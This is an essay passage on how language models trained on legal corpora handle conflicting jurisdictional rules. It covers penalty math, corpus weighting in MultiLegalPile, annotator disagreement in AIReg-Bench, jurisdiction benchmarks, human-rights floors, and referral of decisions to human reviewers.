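Adding and subtracting Σ wᵢ · ln wᵢ splits the penalty into two parts:

L = −Σ wᵢ · ln wᵢ + Σ wᵢ · ln (wᵢ / qᵢ)

The model can't change the first part, because it depends only on the shares. The second part is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the shares and the model's probabilities, which is never negative and is zero only when they are equal. So the model does best by giving each of the three rules a probability equal to its share of the data. Its penalty is then 0.35 + 0.37 + 0.28, or about 1.00 nat (the unit used with natural logarithms).

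| Probabilities for must, may and no rule | Average penalty |
|---|---|
| 50, 35 and 15 per cent | 1.00 |
| A third each | 1.10 |
| 90, 7 and 3 per cent | 1.51 |
| 100 per cent for the right rule, with the state given | 0 |

Neither more data of the same kind nor a larger model would reduce the 1.00. The best available prediction, a 50 per cent probability that a warning is required, also matches no state's law, because each state either requires a warning or does not.

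Users of such a model would get poor advice. Suppose they come from the three groups of states in the same proportions as the data. If the model picks answers at random in proportion to their probabilities, it is right 0.5² + 0.35² + 0.15² of the time, or 39.5 per cent. If it always gives the most probable answer, it is right half the time, and every therapist in the other states gets the answer that she must do something her state doesn't require.

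Including the state in the input can reduce the penalty to zero, at least where that state's rule is clear, but someone then has to decide which state to enter.

A model that hasn't been told the jurisdiction will use whatever clues it has, such as the user's language. In *Which Institutional Frameworks Do Chatbots Assume?*, Wang and Suresh (2026) gave seven models 60 short prompts in English and Chinese on subjects such as taxes and unemployment insurance, without naming a country. When told to give a single answer, the models assumed American rules in 74.5 per cent of replies to English prompts and Chinese rules in 53.3 per cent of replies to Chinese prompts. All seven models showed the same tendency.

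We would expect this behavior from models that had learned which rules usually go with which language, but Wang and Suresh could not establish the cause, and companies may also add hidden instructions. Language is a useful clue to which rules apply for most users, but a poor one for a Chinese speaker in Toronto or the hundreds of millions of people who use English outside the United States.

### How corpus size becomes moral weight

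The 50, 35 and 15 per cent came from how many statements each group of states supplied, and nobody chose them for a moral reason. The same thing happens in real corpora on a much larger scale. *MultiLegalPile* (Niklaus, Matoshi and colleagues, 2023) contains 689 gigabytes of legal text in 24 languages from 17 jurisdictions. English accounts for over half the words, mainly because the corpus includes the Pile of Law.

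| Part of the corpus | Billions of words |
|---|---|
| Pile of Law, 99 per cent American | 43.4 |
| Brazilian court decisions | 12.6 |
| European Union documents | 12.1 |
| French-language court decisions from four countries | 1.2 |
| Slovak legislation | 0.28 |

These amounts reflect what courts and governments publish and how easily researchers can download it. Brazil's courts contribute ten times as many words as the courts of France, Belgium, Luxembourg and French-speaking Switzerland combined. The list of sources includes no collection of Indian law, although the web pages that the team filtered for legal text may contain some.

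The Pile of Law contains about 153 words of American law for every word of Slovak legislation. If the two legal systems disagree on a question and discuss it equally often per word, a model that can't tell which country a user means would do best by giving the American rule a probability of over 99 per cent. A Slovak user would probably get a better answer by asking in Slovak, but might not when asking in English.

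Niklaus and colleagues partly corrected for this by sampling smaller collections more often than their size would imply. The usual formula is:

share of collection i = nᵢᵅ / Σ nⱼᵅ

Here nᵢ is the collection's size and α is a number between 0 and 1. If α is 1, each collection counts in proportion to its size. If α is 0.5, the ratio of 153 to 1 becomes about 12 to 1, and if α is 0, American and Slovak law count equally.

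α was meant to solve a technical problem, that the model would fit American English at the expense of everything else. But when rules conflict and the jurisdiction isn't given, α also determines how much each country's view of right conduct counts. It's hard to say what value would be right. Weighting countries by population would favour India, while weighting them equally would give a Slovak far more influence than an American. Neither method would give a rule more weight for being better.

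### Disagreement within a single law

Even when people know which jurisdiction applies, they can still disagree about what its law requires. Marino, Hunter and colleagues (2025) measured this disagreement for the European Union's AI Act in *AIReg-Bench*. They had a language model write 120 excerpts of technical documentation for fictional AI systems. Six people with legal training, including students and qualified lawyers, judged whether the systems complied with particular articles of the act. Three of them scored each excerpt from 1 (very low probability of compliance) to 5 (very high).

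The researchers measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for agreement by chance, as AC1 does in TenetBench. An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement. The annotators reached 0.651, which the researchers called moderate and too low for strong conclusions. They disagreed most on a case about risk management in a credit-scoring system, which they scored 1, 5 and 5.

Part of the disagreement came from differences in strictness. One annotator tended to score low and another high, and leaving both out raised alpha to 0.786. The remaining disagreement could come from the act's wording, the excerpts' lack of detail or the annotators' inexperience with a new law.

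The researchers then compared ten models with the annotators' median score. Gemini 2.5 Pro, now an old model, came within one point of it on all but seven excerpts, which is impressive for a machine that has to give one answer. But one of the three annotators thought it very unlikely that the credit-scoring system complied. Their scores were 1, 5 and 5, so a model that matched the median of 5 would report with confidence that it did. A developer who trains a model on medians or majority votes teaches it that such disputes don't exist.

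### Asking whose law applies

The most direct remedy is to tell the model which jurisdiction applies. Yang and colleagues tested how well current models use this information, with questions on 55 legal issues in China, California and Germany. When a question named one jurisdiction, GPT-5.6 answered 99.6 per cent correctly and Claude Opus 4.8 answered 98.3 per cent. These scores probably overstate the models' accuracy, because a question entered the benchmark only if three other models had agreed on the answer and the legal sources. GPT-5.6's citations were much less reliable, scoring 60 out of 100 on a measure that penalises both missing and wrong citations.

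The models did worse when they had to match conclusions to all three jurisdictions at once. Claude Opus 4.8 got every match right for 86.9 per cent of questions and GPT-5.6 for 43.7 per cent. GPT-5.6 placed each jurisdiction correctly about half the time, so it seems to have got most questions either wholly right or wholly wrong. The format may have confused it, since a model that mixed up only two jurisdictions would still place the third correctly. A user comparing laws may do better to ask about one jurisdiction at a time.

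Choosing the jurisdiction can be harder than applying its law. According to Kolt and colleagues, the choice could depend on the location of the system, its servers, its developer, its user or the people it affects. Suppose a therapist in Oregon treats a patient in Washington by video, the patient threatens someone in Idaho, and the therapist asks an assistant built in California what to do. *The Tarasoff Rule* classifies Oregon as permitting disclosure and the other three states as requiring action. The therapist therefore has discretion only if the law of her own location applies.

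Courts have rules for such conflicts, but those rules also vary. Kolt and colleagues leave open whether legislators, courts, developers or users should decide which law an AI system applies. If users decide, some will name whichever state has the rule they want. If the system relies on location data, it has to collect information that a therapist or patient may have good reason to keep private. Once it knows the location, it will apply the local law even if that law is cruel.

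### A human-rights floor

A developer could limit that last danger by setting a minimum standard that applies everywhere. The assistant would follow local law unless doing so meant helping to violate a human right. For example, it would refuse to help a government find people to imprison for their religion, even if local law required it.

Such a floor helps much less with the disputes described above. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights protects both life and privacy, so it supports both the person a patient threatens and the patient who wants his therapy kept secret. It doesn't determine how likely the violence must be before the therapist speaks. On executions, the treaties themselves differ. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a 1966 treaty, lets countries that have kept the death penalty use it for the most serious crimes, while a later protocol commits the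 states that join it to abolishing the penalty. A developer who wanted the floor to forbid executions would have to choose the protocol over the covenant.

The floor also raises a problem of authority, because when the assistant overrides a statute, a company's interpretation of a broad declaration prevails over the decision of an elected legislature. That seems acceptable for torture and slavery, on which the texts are clear. It would be much harder to defend for a therapist's duty to warn, on which democracies reasonably differ.

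### Stating the disagreement

An assistant can also tell the user that the rules differ. *WildSEEK* (2026), a test of how models answer people's questions, marks a reply down for assuming American law when the user has not indicated a country, unless the reply clearly acknowledges the assumption or tells the user to check local rules.

Models already do this sometimes. When Wang and Suresh did not specify the form of the answer, models from American companies compared several jurisdictions in 35 per cent of their replies to English prompts. An honest comparison avoids the false confidence of a single answer, and it also works when experts disagree. An assistant could report that two of three annotators thought the credit-scoring system complied and explain why the third did not.

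The drawback is that the user has to do more of the work. A therapist whose patient has just left the office with a gun needs to know what her own state requires. Asking where she practises would help her more than telling her that 35 states require action and nine permit it. But Wang and Suresh warn that frequent questions also burden people, especially newcomers who don't know the local terms. A reasonable compromise is to ask only when the answer would change the advice, and to state the assumption at the start of any reply that can't wait.

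Listing views can also make a weak position look as respectable as a strong one. If 34 courts have read a phrase one way and one court another way, "courts disagree" is true but misleading. The assistant would need to report how many courts hold each view and whether any of those courts' rulings bind the user, which takes more knowledge than saying that courts disagree.

Explaining the dispute doesn't settle what the system should do when it has to act. An agent that manages a clinic's messages still has to decide whether to send the warning.

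### Deferring to a person

For such choices, the agent could stop and refer the decision to a supervisor, a lawyer or an ethics board. This suits irreversible decisions, such as revealing a patient's secret, and it means a court or profession can hold someone responsible. A person can also call the patient or the police, and may learn something that removes the dilemma.

Human review takes time, however, and a threatened victim may not be able to wait. The cost of review also grows with use. Suppose a service handles 10 million conversations a day and refers one in a thousand to human reviewers, who spend ten minutes on each. They would work about 1,667 hours a day, which would require about 208 people on eight-hour shifts. Most of them would probably not be experts in the law of every place the service reaches. A company could save money by referring fewer cases, but the agent would then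 settle the rest by itself.

Deferring does not remove the disagreement either. A developer who sent the credit-scoring system to one of the three AIReg-Bench annotators would have had a one in three chance of reaching the person who scored it 1. Asking all three would have revealed the split but cost three times as much, and somebody would still have had to decide whether the system could go on sale.
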